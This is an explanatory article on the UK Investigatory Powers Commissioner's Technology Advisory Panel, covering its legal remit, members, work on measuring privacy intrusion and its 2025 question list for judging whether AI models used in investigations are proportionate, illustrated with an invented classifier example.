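# The Technology Advisory Panel of the UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Its Work on AI

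## What is the Technology Advisory Panel, who sits on it and what may it do?

The Technology Advisory Panel is a small group of scientists and engineers who advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (the Commissioner), the judge who heads surveillance oversight in the United Kingdom. The panel has five members in late 2026, and the Commissioner is currently Sir Brian Leveson. Parliament provided for the panel in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (the Act), the law behind most digital surveillance by British intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies. The members explain technology to judges and inspectors, warn of coming changes, and look for surveillance methods that intrude less on privacy, but they make no decisions themselves.

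### Warrants, judges and proportionality

Under the Act, a public authority can intercept calls and messages, hack into phones and computers, or obtain communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not the content. The more intrusive powers need a warrant. A minister, or a senior officer in some police cases, decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision. This "double lock" has covered all warrants for investigatory powers since 6 November 2018, according to the chronology in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, a 2025 interview with the panel's chair, Dame Muffy Calder.

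Whoever issues the warrant has to conclude that it is necessary and proportionate, and the judge reviews that conclusion. The legal test of proportionality requires that the aim justify the intrusion, that the intrusion go no further than the aim needs, and that the two be in fair balance. Suppose detectives looking for a kidnap victim want the records of every phone that passed a certain lay-by in a certain hour. The aim is serious and the period is short, but most of those phones belong to passers-by, and lawyers call the effect on them collateral intrusion. Proportionality then depends on whether a narrower request would work and, if not, whether the chance of finding the victim outweighs the intrusion on the strangers. Few judges could assess this without technical help, because they would need to know how precise the location data are, what software can infer from them, and how soon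 the police can delete the records they don't need.

The Commissioner and his fellow judges work through the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which authorises the use of covert powers and inspects it afterwards. IPCO oversees over 600 public authorities, according to the Prime Minister's statement presenting the Commissioner's annual report to Parliament (Starmer, 2025). The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (Leveson, 2025) records more than 300,000 authorised applications and warrants in the year, and 393 inspections. The Home Secretary gave IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies) had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024/25, according to Computer Weekly.

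### What the statute provides

Section 246 of the Act, in *Part 8 Oversight arrangements*, came into force on 13 February 2017. It requires the Commissioner to ensure that the panel exists. The panel advises on the impact of changing technology on the powers whose use the Commissioner reviews, and on the availability and development of techniques for using those powers "while minimising interference with privacy". It can therefore propose less intrusive ways of doing the same job, as well as warn about the effects of new technology.

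The Commissioner may direct the panel to advise him on anything within those two subjects, and it must then do so. It may also advise him without being asked. The panel may advise the Secretary of State (in practice the Home Secretary) or the Scottish Ministers as it thinks fit, "whether or not requested to do so", but ministers, unlike the Commissioner, cannot order it to. Its advice to the Scottish Ministers must be limited to matters for which they are responsible.

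According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, the panel may advise ministers "if asked to do so". Neither the Act nor the panel's description of its remit in its report for 2024 includes this condition. The page may reflect usual practice, but it does not mention that the panel is free to write to the Home Secretary on its own initiative. IPCO also lists the Judicial Commissioners in general among those the panel advises, whereas section 246 mentions only the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

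The Act does not define "technology". In its report for 2019, printed in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, the panel interpreted the word broadly, to include all relevant science and mathematics, and put law, partisan politics and moral philosophy outside its remit. That boundary is hard to apply to proportionality, a legal question that involves a good deal of engineering. The judge decides whether a warrant is lawful, but on the panel's own reading, its members can tell the judge how much a technique reveals, about whom, and whether another technique would reveal less.

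Under section 247, also in *Part 8 Oversight arrangements*, the Commissioner appoints as many members as he considers necessary. There is no minimum number, required qualification or fixed term, and each member serves on the terms of their appointment. Members must not do anything that they believe would go against the public interest or harm national security, the fight against serious crime or the country's economy. Regardless of what they believe, they must also not jeopardise an intelligence, security or police operation, compromise the safety of those involved, or "unduly impede" the effectiveness of an intelligence service, a police force, a government department or the armed forces.

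Section 247 gives each member of the panel the same information powers that Judicial Commissioners have under section 235(2) and (7), so a single member, and not only the panel as a body, can require organisations to hand over documents and information. Calder described this more loosely to Computer Weekly, saying that "theoretically, we are allowed to go anywhere and ask anything we want to", short of holding up an investigation, but section 247 covers only information. The panel had never used the power by the time of that interview, and Calder attributed its access to trust.

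The effect of the panel's power to insist on documents is hard to judge because nobody has used it. Agencies may cooperate partly because they know a member could insist. But in 2023 the then Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner himself certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. IPCO reported that the Commissioner obtained them only in September 2024, after challenging the decision. A panel member who insisted on a document might face a similar delay.

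Readers can easily confuse the panel with the Technical Advisory Board, which appears one section earlier in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Under section 245, the Secretary of State appoints the Board, whose members represent two groups with interests that must be balanced. The first is companies that may receive government notices, for example to retain customers' data or to maintain a technical capability for interception, and the second is the bodies entitled to apply for warrants and authorisations. Calder told Computer Weekly that the members of her panel, by contrast, "aren't representing anything". Computer Weekly mixed up the two names, printing "Technical Advisory Panel" throughout its interview, and IPCO (2025) did the same in its own newsletter that spring. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 surveillance journalism and encryption stories of 2025* reported that the Home Office had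 failed to renew the Board members' contracts.

### How the panel works

The Commissioner and the panel's chair agreed a working protocol in March 2019 and another version in January 2022. The 2022 version covers the panel's structure and functions and, in IPCO's words, "the basis of their working relationship". The panel's strategy, published in March 2021, divides its statutory role into six workstreams. Where the two documents differ, IPCO gives the protocol precedence.

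People cannot apply to join the panel, Calder told Computer Weekly. Its members discuss which skills it lacks and who might supply them, and the Commissioner chooses a candidate on the chair's advice. The candidate must then pass developed vetting, the most thorough level of British security clearance. Calder also said that IPCO contracts each member for 20 days a year, though she works more than that. In 2019 members worked an average of 25 days, paid at an agreed daily rate, and one civil servant spent half their time as the panel's secretary.

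Five members at 20 days each provide 100 working days a year, less than half of one full-time job. That is too little time to check ordinary casework, given several hundred inspections and several hundred thousand authorisations. Calder acknowledges this, saying "it would be rare that we get involved in specific details."

The members divide their time about equally between advising the judges, going on inspections and watching for new technology. They may give advice in a written paper or over the phone. For 2019, the panel listed briefings on end-to-end encryption, drones, blockchain, machine learning and internet connection records. IPCO noted that members also dealt informally with ad hoc queries from judges and inspectors.

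One example of this advice concerns internet connection records, which phone and internet companies generate. They show which online services a customer has used, such as a website or a messaging app, but not what the customer read or wrote there. In 2019 a panel member advised a Judicial Commissioner before the judge decided whether to approve notices requiring two telecommunications companies to retain such records for a first trial. Calder told Computer Weekly that a web address cannot always be cleanly separated from the content behind it, so a record meant to show only where someone went can also disclose what they looked at. She called the panel's contribution "significant", though this is the panel's own assessment.

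At inspections, members help inspectors question agencies about their technology. An inspector may know what they want to find out but not know enough about a system to ask for it, and Calder said that members help to phrase the question "or indeed understand the answer". The visits also teach members how agencies use technology in practice. In 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency, the Metropolitan Police and Police Scotland. They have also attended inspections of GCHQ's "equities process", in which officials decide whether to tell a supplier about a flaw in its product or keep it secret so that agencies can use it for hacking. Calder has no view on where that balance should lie, and told the magazine that "we don't set policy".

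The panel did its heaviest recorded inspection work in its early years. In late 2018 IPCO, with help from panel members, found serious deficiencies in the computer environment where MI5 held data obtained under warrant. Inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 between March and September 2019, again with the panel's help. The panel described its support as "crucial" in its report for that year, but neither the panel nor IPCO has published what that support involved.

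The third part of the panel's work is horizon scanning, which means raising a technology because an agency could use it, even if no agency is known to do so. In 2024 the panel brought back its "portfolios of work", each of which covers some current or emerging technologies, including AI, and is led by one member. The panel named two subjects for the period ahead: AI and proportionality, and the effects of 5G and 6G mobile networks.

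The panel's advice is not binding. IPCO says the panel "cannot constrain any decision of the Judicial Commissioners", though Calder said that nobody had ignored its advice in her time.

### What the public gets to see

The Commissioner decides whether to publish the panel's advice. Much of it is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* publications page, which carries unclassified "samples" of the kind of advice he receives. Because the Commissioner selects the published papers, they may not be typical of the rest.

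The panel has published few documents. In 2021 it published short explanations of cryptography, cloud computing and data flows, and a report on metrics for judging proportionality. In November 2022 it published two papers on the factors that make surveillance intrusive. The next advice on its publications list is the AI Proportionality Assessment Aid of April 2025. Since then the panel has added only its members' registers of interests, in July 2025 and July 2026.

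IPCO warns on the same page that none of the papers is a statement of its policy or regulatory position. A police force would therefore not meet the regulator's requirements just by following a paper, or breach them just by ignoring one. IPCO also wrote that the assessment aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality.

The panel must send its yearly report to the Commissioner after the end of each calendar year, with a copy to the Secretary of State and, for matters within their responsibility, to the Scottish Ministers. The Act does not require anyone to publish it, but the Commissioner agreed to do so in his own annual report, as IPCO recorded in the volume for 2018. The Commissioner's report goes first to the Prime Minister, who decides, in consultation with IPCO, whether any of it is too sensitive to publish. The panel submitted its report for 2024 in June 2025, but Parliament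 did not receive it until 16 December. IPCO was quicker with its annual report for 2025, which it published on 29 October 2026. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) covered that report's findings on GCHQ the next day.

### The members

Sir Bernard Silverman, a statistician and former chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, became the panel's first chair in 2017. Calder, John Davies and Derek McAuley, a professor of digital economy at Nottingham, joined him in 2018, and the panel held its first formal meeting that December. Daryl Burns, a cryptographer and former deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, was a member by 2019. Two specialists in data and machine learning joined later, Niall Adams of Imperial College London in 2020 and Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton in 2021. McAuley and Ramchurn left in December 2023.

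Calder took over as chair on 1 March 2022. IPCO's *New Chair of the Technology Advisory Panel appointed* (2022) had Silverman staying on until that summer, but by Computer Weekly's chronology he remained an ordinary member until June 2023. Leveson has since reappointed Calder for a further two years, as IPCO (2026) announced on 1 January. In the same announcement she thanked Burns and Karen Danesi, a former director at GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, who were both leaving the panel that year. Neither is on IPCO's list of November 2026, which has these five names:

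| Member | Background | Joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dame Muffy Calder (chair) | Computer scientist at Glasgow; former Chief Scientific Adviser for Scotland | 2018 |
| John Davies | Engineer and consultant; earlier career in a government agency and at the defence company BAE Systems | 2018 |
| Richard Mortier | Professor of computing at Cambridge, working on privacy-preserving use of personal data | 2021 |
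| Alison Etheridge | Professor of probability at Oxford | 2023 |
| Duncan Attwell | Former head of profession for mathematics and cryptography in a large government agency | After July 2025 |

Members declare their outside interests in a public register, which IPCO last renewed in July 2026. The entries in IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel's Register of Interests July 2025* (2025) are mostly academic. Calder and Mortier had research money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, and Etheridge sat on that council's governing body. Davies declared his consultancy, Cheltenham Systems. Burns, then still a member, was advising two companies, one in quantum technology and the other in biometric security, including face and voice recognition. The register is useful for checking IPCO's biographies, which are less up to date. In November 2026 the website still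 listed Mortier as President of Christ's College, Cambridge, a post he had declared would end on 30 September 2025.

In 2025, half of the panel's members were academics and half came from the defence industry and the intelligence services, a mix that has drawn criticism. Now that Burns and Danesi have left and Attwell has joined, the panel has three academics and two members from the defence industry or the intelligence services.

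## Can intrusion into privacy be measured, and can technology reduce it?

On 14 November 2018, a few weeks before its first formal meeting, the panel co-hosted a one-day conference in Cambridge on the "metrics of privacy". A Judicial Commissioner has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and a common scale of intrusion would let the Commissioner do this by comparing two numbers. Calder, who joined the panel that month, told Computer Weekly that early on she "thought, we can quantify this."

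The panel's partners were the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College and two research programmes, Horizon Digital Economy Research and PETRAS, which studies internet-connected devices. Statisticians and computer scientists attended, along with campaigners from Privacy International and the Open Rights Group. IPCO published the panel's *Report on the Metrics of Privacy Conference* in 2019. IPCO's annual reports describe the day as a consultation on how to measure intrusion, and do not mention any measure that the delegates agreed on.

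The next attempt was the Technology Advisory Panel's *Privacy intrusion metrics*, which IPCO published in October 2021. It sets out concepts for metrics that could help people judge proportionality. IPCO describes it as both a primer on quantitative methods and a plan for further research, which suggests the panel did not yet have a working measure. No later paper on the panel's publications list reports results from that research. In June 2022 members attended a workshop with Leveson on the metrics of intrusion, but the papers that followed in November contained no metric.

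### Why counting does not produce a scale

Calder's own example compared data about a few people over a longer period with data about a few people over a shorter one. If nothing else differs, the longer period is more intrusive, and counting days is enough. Comparison is harder when one count goes up as another goes down. Suppose the police could track the phones of three people for 100 days, or of 300 people for one day. Both options come to 300 person-days, but the first would reveal where three people sleep, worship and see a doctor. The second would reveal little about anyone, though it would affect a hundred times as many people, most of them probably of no interest to the police. Counting records doesn't help much either, because one line in a medical file can reveal more than a thousand lines of the electoral register.

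Counts can therefore rank two methods only when one is no worse than the other on every count. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many days of intrusion on strangers equal a month of intrusion on a suspect, and no measurement can determine that. By 2025 Calder had come to doubt that intrusion could be measured numerically. She told Computer Weekly that she was "not sure we will ever have" such a measure, because too much depends on context. The magazine went further than she did, describing measurement as impossible in its heading for the passage.

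Some researchers think relying on judgement is the bigger mistake. Wagner and Boiten (2017), in *Privacy Risk Assessment*, objected that existing assessments depend on experienced analysts picking the "correct" level on, for example, a five-point scale. They argued that quantifying the risk more scientifically would make assessments more accurate and reliable. They were writing about new systems, where a designer can compare two versions of the same product. A judge reviewing a warrant also has to weigh the intrusion against a possible murder or bombing, which a privacy metric would not measure. But their complaint about consistency still applies to warrants, because two judges may weigh the same facts differently, and without a scale it is hard to show that either is wrong.

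### The 2022 lists of factors

In November 2022, the panel listed what decision-makers should consider and left the weighing to them. The Technology Advisory Panel's *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) contain three lists. The first covers the collection and analysis of data, including the urgency of the case, what the data would add to existing information, how much investigators would collect, and when they would delete it. The second covers how many people the intrusion affects, whether they are targets or bystanders, how sensitive the data are, how the effect grows across a population, and who gets access. The third covers resources, which are typically not IPCO's concern. A two-page version, the Technology Advisory Panel's *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), leaves out the resources and the discussion of trade-offs.

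The panel starred seven factors that usually carry more weight, including urgency and the amount and sensitivity of the data. It did not star the consideration of alternatives. Under that heading, decision-makers have to explain why they are not using other methods, what they would lose by choosing this one, and how efficient and effective each is. None of the questions is directly about whether another method would intrude less, although that is part of the legal test.

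The guidelines still include some mathematics, as sketched curves that plot one factor against another. The panel calls the examples "contrived". In one, investigators collect the day and month of birth of everyone who enters a building. There are only 366 possible dates, so the value of collecting more levels off. If births were spread evenly over a 365-day year, the first thousand visitors would yield about 340 dates, and the next thousand could add no more than about 25, while the number of people affected would double. In another example, investigators compare sets of phone numbers to see which ones recur. The first few sets are informative, but later ones add so many irrelevant numbers that the insight declines.

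A third example is software that detects movement and passes doubtful results to a person. If the number of doubtful results rises exponentially with the software's uncertainty, people soon cannot check them all. A different algorithm might make the rise linear, so people could keep up for longer.

Curves like these can help even without a unit for measuring intrusion. Where the value of more data has levelled off but the number of bystanders is still rising, the case for collecting more is weak. This requires knowing the shape of the curves, however, and the panel gives no method for finding it from operational data. The panel also says that "Guidelines are guidelines not tramlines", meaning that they need not be followed rigidly.

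### The CETaS framework

Calder then worked on the subject outside the panel. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) proposed a framework for judging automated analytics, which means using algorithms to analyse data, with or without a person inspecting it. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published the report. It drew on the panel's work on metrics, and Burns, then a panel member, commented on a draft. The panel later based its AI assessment aid on the framework, according to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*. Because their people and material overlap so much, the panel's agreement with CETaS is weak evidence that either is right.

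Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 14 participants from government agencies, law enforcement and legal practice outside government. They gave interviewees three fictitious scenarios and asked them to judge necessity and proportionality as a practitioner would. They acknowledge that the sample was small, which limits how far the findings generalise, and that it included few academics or people without practical experience. The report covers the analysis of data an authority already holds, not its original collection.

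The framework groups its questions under six factors:

| Factor | Examples of what it asks |
| --- | --- |
| Datasets | How sensitive are the data? Could anonymised or synthetic data replace real people's data in training? |
| Results | How accurate and explainable are they? Could they lead to more collection, or feed another system automatically? |
| Human inspection | At what point does a person look, and can the staff available review that much material? |
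| Tool design | What biases does the algorithm have? How soon will it need retraining? |
| Data management | Who has access, and when will the authority delete each dataset? |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent is the case, and is there enough computing power to meet the deadline? |

Several questions concern differences between the data a tool was trained on and the data it later analyses. If the training data is more accurate or has different biases, the tool may produce wrong results, and investigators may then intrude on people for no reason. Janjeva and colleagues want the answers to show which proposals need closer internal scrutiny, but the answers do not determine whether a proposal is proportionate.

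The framework covers four factors that interview participants rarely or never mentioned: how intrusion scales across a population, whether a tool is a prototype, what computing resources it needs, and the details of data volume. The panel's 2022 guidelines also cover all four.

The participants disagreed about using numbers to measure intrusion. Those with a legal background were generally the most wary, and one law enforcement representative feared that a mathematical approach would give "false confidence". A lawyer outside government thought figures might help an agency explain its case to the Judicial Commissioners, but doubted that they could reflect individual circumstances. Another suggestion was to score each technique separately and then adjust for "cocktails of techniques" that reveal more together than they would alone.

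Janjeva and colleagues also cite a study in which legal experts' existing policy preferences appeared to affect what they judged proportionate. This is a good reason to make everyone answer the same questions, though a biased official can still give the convenient ones more weight. When the framework was published, nobody knew whether it would improve decisions. The main recommendation was that organisations adopt it and find out how much it helps.

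### Does a machine intrude less than a person?

If a computer scans a million messages and shows ten of them to an analyst, on one view the serious intrusion affects only the people behind those ten. A government lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that selection by machine does invade privacy, but that it mattered that the early stages were not "apparent to human consciousness". Automation may also reduce the amount people have to read and make targeting more precise. The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing the data is intrusive, so everyone whose messages were scanned is affected, whether a person or a machine read them. A law enforcement lawyer took a position in between, saying that nobody should let a computer do what they would not let a human do, but that beyond that test the computer might "perhaps" be less intrusive.

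Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police in court over live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the impact on his privacy was negligible and held that it did not carry more weight because many others had experienced it too, writing that this "is not a question of simple multiplication." Under the report's interpretation of the case, the system materially intrudes on someone only if it flags a possible match and an officer then reviews it.

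Critics reply that this ignores scale, because such systems put large groups under surveillance even if each person loses very little privacy. The court was considering one man's complaint, whereas a judge reviewing a warrant must consider collateral intrusion on everyone else. The Act also sets particular safeguards for bulk personal datasets, most of whose subjects are of no interest to the intelligence agencies. Bridges is therefore a weaker precedent for warrants than it might appear.

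One of the panel's 2022 examples is a door camera that stores a picture only if the face matches a person of interest. The panel's curve for this system shows collateral intrusion hardly rising, because the system keeps almost nothing about other visitors. But the camera has to examine every visitor's face to check for a match, and anyone who counts that processing as intrusion would draw a steadily rising line.

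Janjeva and colleagues leave open whether automation reduces intrusion. The argument that it does is strongest when software discards the data it does not need and a person checks the rest. It is much weaker when the output goes straight into another automated system, because someone may then suffer the consequences without any person having read the data. One interviewee also wondered whether using AI would lead to more authorised collection, which could cancel out the gain from having fewer people read each message.

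### Linked systems and training data

Authorities usually assess proportionality case by case. Five systems might each pass that assessment, yet together reveal far more if each uses the results of the one before. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor this cumulative intrusion. As a basic step, an organisation could compare its number of automated systems with earlier years, record how fast its data processing is growing, and map which systems pass results to others, including those in other organisations. These figures are easy to collect, but they measure activity rather than intrusion. The number of systems might fall only because the agency had merged three of them into a more powerful one.

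Training raises a different difficulty because it may intrude on privacy years before it brings any benefit. An agency might need to hold a large amount of real people's data for longer than usual to build a tool that later gathers less, such as facial recognition that stops a camera from storing irrelevant images. Some interviewees considered using data for research or development less intrusive than drawing conclusions about a particular person in a live investigation. According to the report, the initial intrusion may be justified, provided the agency measures whether the promised reduction occurs.

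That condition raises the same problem the panel had been unable to solve. An agency can count the images it stored before and after it introduced the tool, but to show that the saving outweighs the intrusion in training, it would have to compare different data about different people over different periods, as in Calder's example. As a simpler safeguard, the agency could state the expected saving in advance, in images or records, and stop if it does not appear. One law enforcement lawyer told the researchers that their organisation had already stopped projects when it no longer expected them to achieve their aims.

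### Privacy-enhancing technologies

The panel's remit also covers less intrusive techniques. Many of these are privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while revealing less of it. The CDEI, a UK government advisory body on data ethics, divides them into traditional and emerging technologies. Traditional ones include encrypting data in storage and in transit, and removing identifying details. Emerging ones include homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remain encrypted, and secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

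Suppose the police want to know whether any of 20 suspects' phone numbers appear among a company's ten million customers. They could give the company the numbers and reveal whom they suspect, or copy the company's records and hold data about millions of strangers. With secure multi-party computation, the two sides could find the matches and learn almost nothing else. According to the *Reference table* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the technique needs significant computing resources and can involve a lot of communication between the parties. It also doesn't reduce the intrusion for customers whose numbers match.

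Janjeva and colleagues thought these technologies could let an agency query data at source instead of keeping its own copy. They doubted that this would change much in the short term, given the computing requirements and questions about technical readiness. They also quoted a Royal Society report of January 2023 that found the business case "unclear for potential users". These doubts are more than three years old, but official advice was still cautious in 2025. Schneier (2025) reported in *NCSC Guidance on “Advanced Cryptography”* that GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to start from a clear statement of their problem rather than from a technique they hoped to use.

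The panel has published almost nothing on the subject. Its list of publications, which runs to July 2026, contains no paper on privacy-enhancing technologies. The panel's *Encryption Primer* (2021), written in 2019, is a short explanation of encryption. *Encryption technologies guidance note* (2021) concentrates on cryptography for communications rather than on analysing data while they stay encrypted. *Challenges in data tracking* (2021), also written in 2019, answers questions about how to understand and control the flow of data within and between organisations. This is relevant to privacy because an agency cannot delete a copy it has lost track of.

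The panel's most practical public suggestions for reducing intrusion are in the 2022 guidelines. They are mostly ordinary data management: limiting who has access, redacting or deleting what investigators do not need, and not storing irrelevant images. The panel may have said more in its secret advice.

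## How does the panel suggest judging whether an AI model is proportionate?

The Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* is a four-page list of questions about an AI model, which IPCO released on 17 April 2025. The panel started from the CETaS framework, added questions and arranged them by the stages of a model's life: concept, development, operation and exploitation of results. The aid has 26 questions across the four stages and nine more for an overall judgement. The panel had found no way to measure intrusion, and the aid gives no method for scoring the answers.

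### Whom the aid is for, and its status

Accounts of the intended users differ. Computer Weekly wrote that the aid would help the police, the intelligence services and the other bodies that IPCO regulates, and that other organisations could use it too. IPCO's newsletter presented it as a tool for models "used in investigatory contexts". In the aid itself, the panel offers a general framework that is not restricted to investigatory powers or public authorities and may also help the people who commission, design, test and govern models. The panel writes in the introduction that the aid is "mainly directed at the latter", but does not set out two alternatives beforehand. The next paragraph mentions both IPCO's own use of AI and its use by the authorities IPCO oversees, so an earlier draft probably distinguished between the two.

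The paper is meant to check that a model is the appropriate tool for the task. Like the panel's other papers, it is not IPCO policy, and the panel writes that it is not the legal test of proportionality. A warrant could still fail even if the model passed the paper's check, for instance because the offence was too minor to justify reading anyone's messages.

The aid concentrates on data-driven models, which learn from examples. A programmer can write a rule that flags every message containing a certain account number, and anyone can read the rule and see what it does. A data-driven model instead learns from messages that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant. It may flag a suspect's messages even if they avoid the obvious words, but its behaviour depends on the examples, so many of the panel's questions are about data.

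### Concept

Before anyone builds the model, the panel asks whether the capability is new, a step change in scale, or only a small improvement on something the authority already has. It then asks why AI is more appropriate than another automated approach, including "why is the past a good predictor of future behaviour" and why fixed rules would not do. A model trained on last year's fraud is of little use if the fraudsters have changed their methods. The comparison at this point is only with other automation, so anyone using the panel's aid does not have to explain why a few detectives could not do the job without it.

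The panel asks about the impact of false positives, which are irrelevant items that the model flags, and false negatives, which are relevant items that it misses. It also asks whether the capability is appropriate when urgency or potential harm is high, low or both. Other questions cover which biases are unavoidable and how they affect different communities, how often the authority will retrain and retest the model, and whether more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion later. The panel also asks who may change the model's settings and when, which matters because one change can multiply the number of strangers whose messages somebody reads.

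### Development

Eleven questions cover training and testing. The panel expects the answers to be in the model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, and in the "warrantry", the paperwork behind the warrants. The authority should be able to justify how much data it uses, say where the data came from and who vouches for them, and consider what someone could infer from them. For example, a phone's location records could suggest its owner's religion if they show regular visits to a mosque or a church.

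The data used in training, testing and operation should also match in detail, bias and quality. If a developer trains and tests a model on transcripts typed by professionals, but the police run it on automatic transcripts full of errors, the test results will be a poor guide to how it will perform.

When another company supplies data or a trained model, the panel asks what assurances exist about the data, the supplier's competence and the openness of its process. If the authority then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the authority's own material, the panel asks whether that material could leak back to the supplier. Labelling can also add to the intrusion, because the people who label examples may record sensitive facts that the model does not need.

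The panel treats human inspection as both an intrusion and a safeguard. It asks why people need to look at the data, and whether the authority could reduce the amount they inspect or should increase it.

### Operation and exploitation

One concept may lead to several models, and each model may serve several operations, so a satisfactory answer at the concept stage does not show that a particular use is proportionate. When an authority wants to use a model, the panel asks whether the use is appropriate, given the likely errors, the quality of the data and the urgency. It asks whether people can understand the results and act on them and, if someone has to inspect the results, whether there are too many to inspect. It also asks whether results arrive in stages or in order of priority, so that the authority can stop the operation before the model produces more results than needed. The process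 should withstand evidential scrutiny, which matters if a case reaches court.

The exploitation stage has only three questions. They cover who and what receives the results and whether those people understand the limits of AI, what happens after an adverse outcome, and what the panel calls "model chains". In a model chain, one model's results go straight into another as data for training or analysis, without a person in between. The results may also determine what the authority collects next. If one model wrongly flags a message and a second is trained on it as a true example, the second may repeat the mistake, and investigators may struggle to find where it started.

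### The overall judgement

The panel closes with nine questions on these points. It asks whether the volume and sensitivity of the data are minimal, whether human inspection is minimal and feasible, and whether biases and uncertainties are justified, minimal and transparent. It also asks whether testing is adequate, with any statistical concerns balanced against urgency, whether the data are properly sourced and managed, and whether intrusion on communities is minimal and related to the purpose. If the model triggers further collection or another AI tool, the panel asks whether human judgement is involved. The eighth question is whether reports of errors lead to changes. The ninth is whether staff have suitable training and certification and whether all processes would withstand evidential scrutiny.

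These questions cover well the part of the legal test that requires an intrusion to go no further than its aim needs. They hardly address the fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. An authority could collect as little data as possible for a purpose that does not justify collecting any. The panel says its aid is not the legal test, so it could reply that this balance is for the minister and the judge. But the nine questions are headed "Overall evaluation of proportionality", and a hurried reader could take good answers to mean that the whole test is satisfied.

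### An invented example

Suppose investigators hold 1,000,000 messages, of which 200 are relevant to their case. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, scores each message and flags those above a threshold. The investigators can choose a low threshold (setting A), which finds 90% of the relevant messages but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or a higher one (setting B), which finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%. One person can review 200 messages a day. All the figures are invented.

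| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant messages flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Relevant messages missed | 20 | 60 |
| Irrelevant messages flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flagged messages that are relevant | 3.5% | 22% |
| Time for one person to review them | about 26 days | about 3 days |

The panel asks whether human inspection is achievable. That depends on the staff available as much as on the model. For setting A, one reviewer would need more than a month of working days to complete the review, while a team of nine could do it in three days.

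The closing question, about minimal inspection, addresses collateral intrusion. Setting A finds 40 more relevant messages than setting B, but people read about 4,500 more irrelevant ones, or roughly 112 for each extra find. Whether that is too many depends on the case, which is why the panel asks about the impact of false positives and false negatives together. If the 40 messages might reveal where a kidnapper is holding a child, many people would accept the extra intrusion. In an inquiry into minor fraud, setting B looks easier to defend. The software scans all million messages under either setting, so anyone who considers scanning itself intrusive will object to both.

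A tight deadline can favour setting B, even though setting A finds more relevant messages. Suppose one reviewer has seven days and the flagged messages arrive in no particular order. Under setting A, the reviewer would get through 1,400 of about 5,180 messages and could expect to see 49 of the relevant ones. Under setting B, they would see all 140 by the fourth day. The panel's question about staged or prioritised results suggests a better method. The reviewer could start with the highest-scoring messages, which are the ones setting B would flag, and then decide whether finding the remaining 40 relevant messages justifies 4,500 more intrusions.

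The panel also asks which statistical measures the developers used in testing and why they are appropriate. Setting A classifies 99.5% of all messages correctly and setting B more than 99.9%, but a useless model that flagged nothing would score 99.98%, because only 200 messages in a million are relevant. A test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages would also mislead, because more than 99% of the messages flagged under setting A would be relevant, compared with 3.5% in the real operation. This is a good reason to insist, as the panel does, that test data match operational data.

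Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a tenth of the messages were in a minority language and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.5% of them. Those messages would account for about half of setting A's false positives, but the overall rate would still be 0.5%. An authority would notice the disparity only if it checked the groups separately, as the panel suggests by asking about differential intrusion on communities.

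### No scores, thresholds or duty to answer

The aid does not determine which setting the investigators should choose. Two police forces could consider every question and still choose opposite settings for the same task. The panel says that not every question will apply in every context and that "there are no correct or incorrect answers". The aid sets no maximum error rate, and no answer would require an authority to abandon a model. It also does not require anyone to write the answers down or show them to a judge.

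There is a good case for avoiding thresholds. Computer Weekly reports that the panel has also advised on automated speaker recognition, and in that field the consequences of an error rate depend on how the tool is used. A tool that wrongly matches one voice in 200 may be useful for deciding which of two people is speaking in a recording. If it were used to search for one suspect among a million callers, it would produce about 5,000 false matches. A single limit for both uses would be too lax for one or needlessly strict for the other, and authorities might treat any figure below it as automatically acceptable.

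This argument does not justify leaving the answers optional. A force could be required to record its chosen setting, the number of false positives it expects and who will review them, even if no one fixes a limit in advance. An inspector could then ask why the force chose that setting and compare the expected number of false positives with the actual number. The lack of a written record is therefore a more serious weakness than the lack of a score. The panel could not require written answers itself, because it only advises. IPCO could ask for them during inspections, but it did not publish the aid as its own policy.

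### General-purpose models and agents

The panel does not mention general-purpose models or AI agents by name, so readers must infer how its questions apply to them. The stages fit best when an authority decides on a purpose, has a model built for it and then uses the model. A large language model, which can summarise, translate and answer questions about almost any text, is already developed when an authority buys it. The authority usually cannot reduce the volume of training data or check how people labelled it, and may not know what the data were. Most of the development questions then reduce to the one about a supplier's assurances, and the supplier's model card may not cover the rest.

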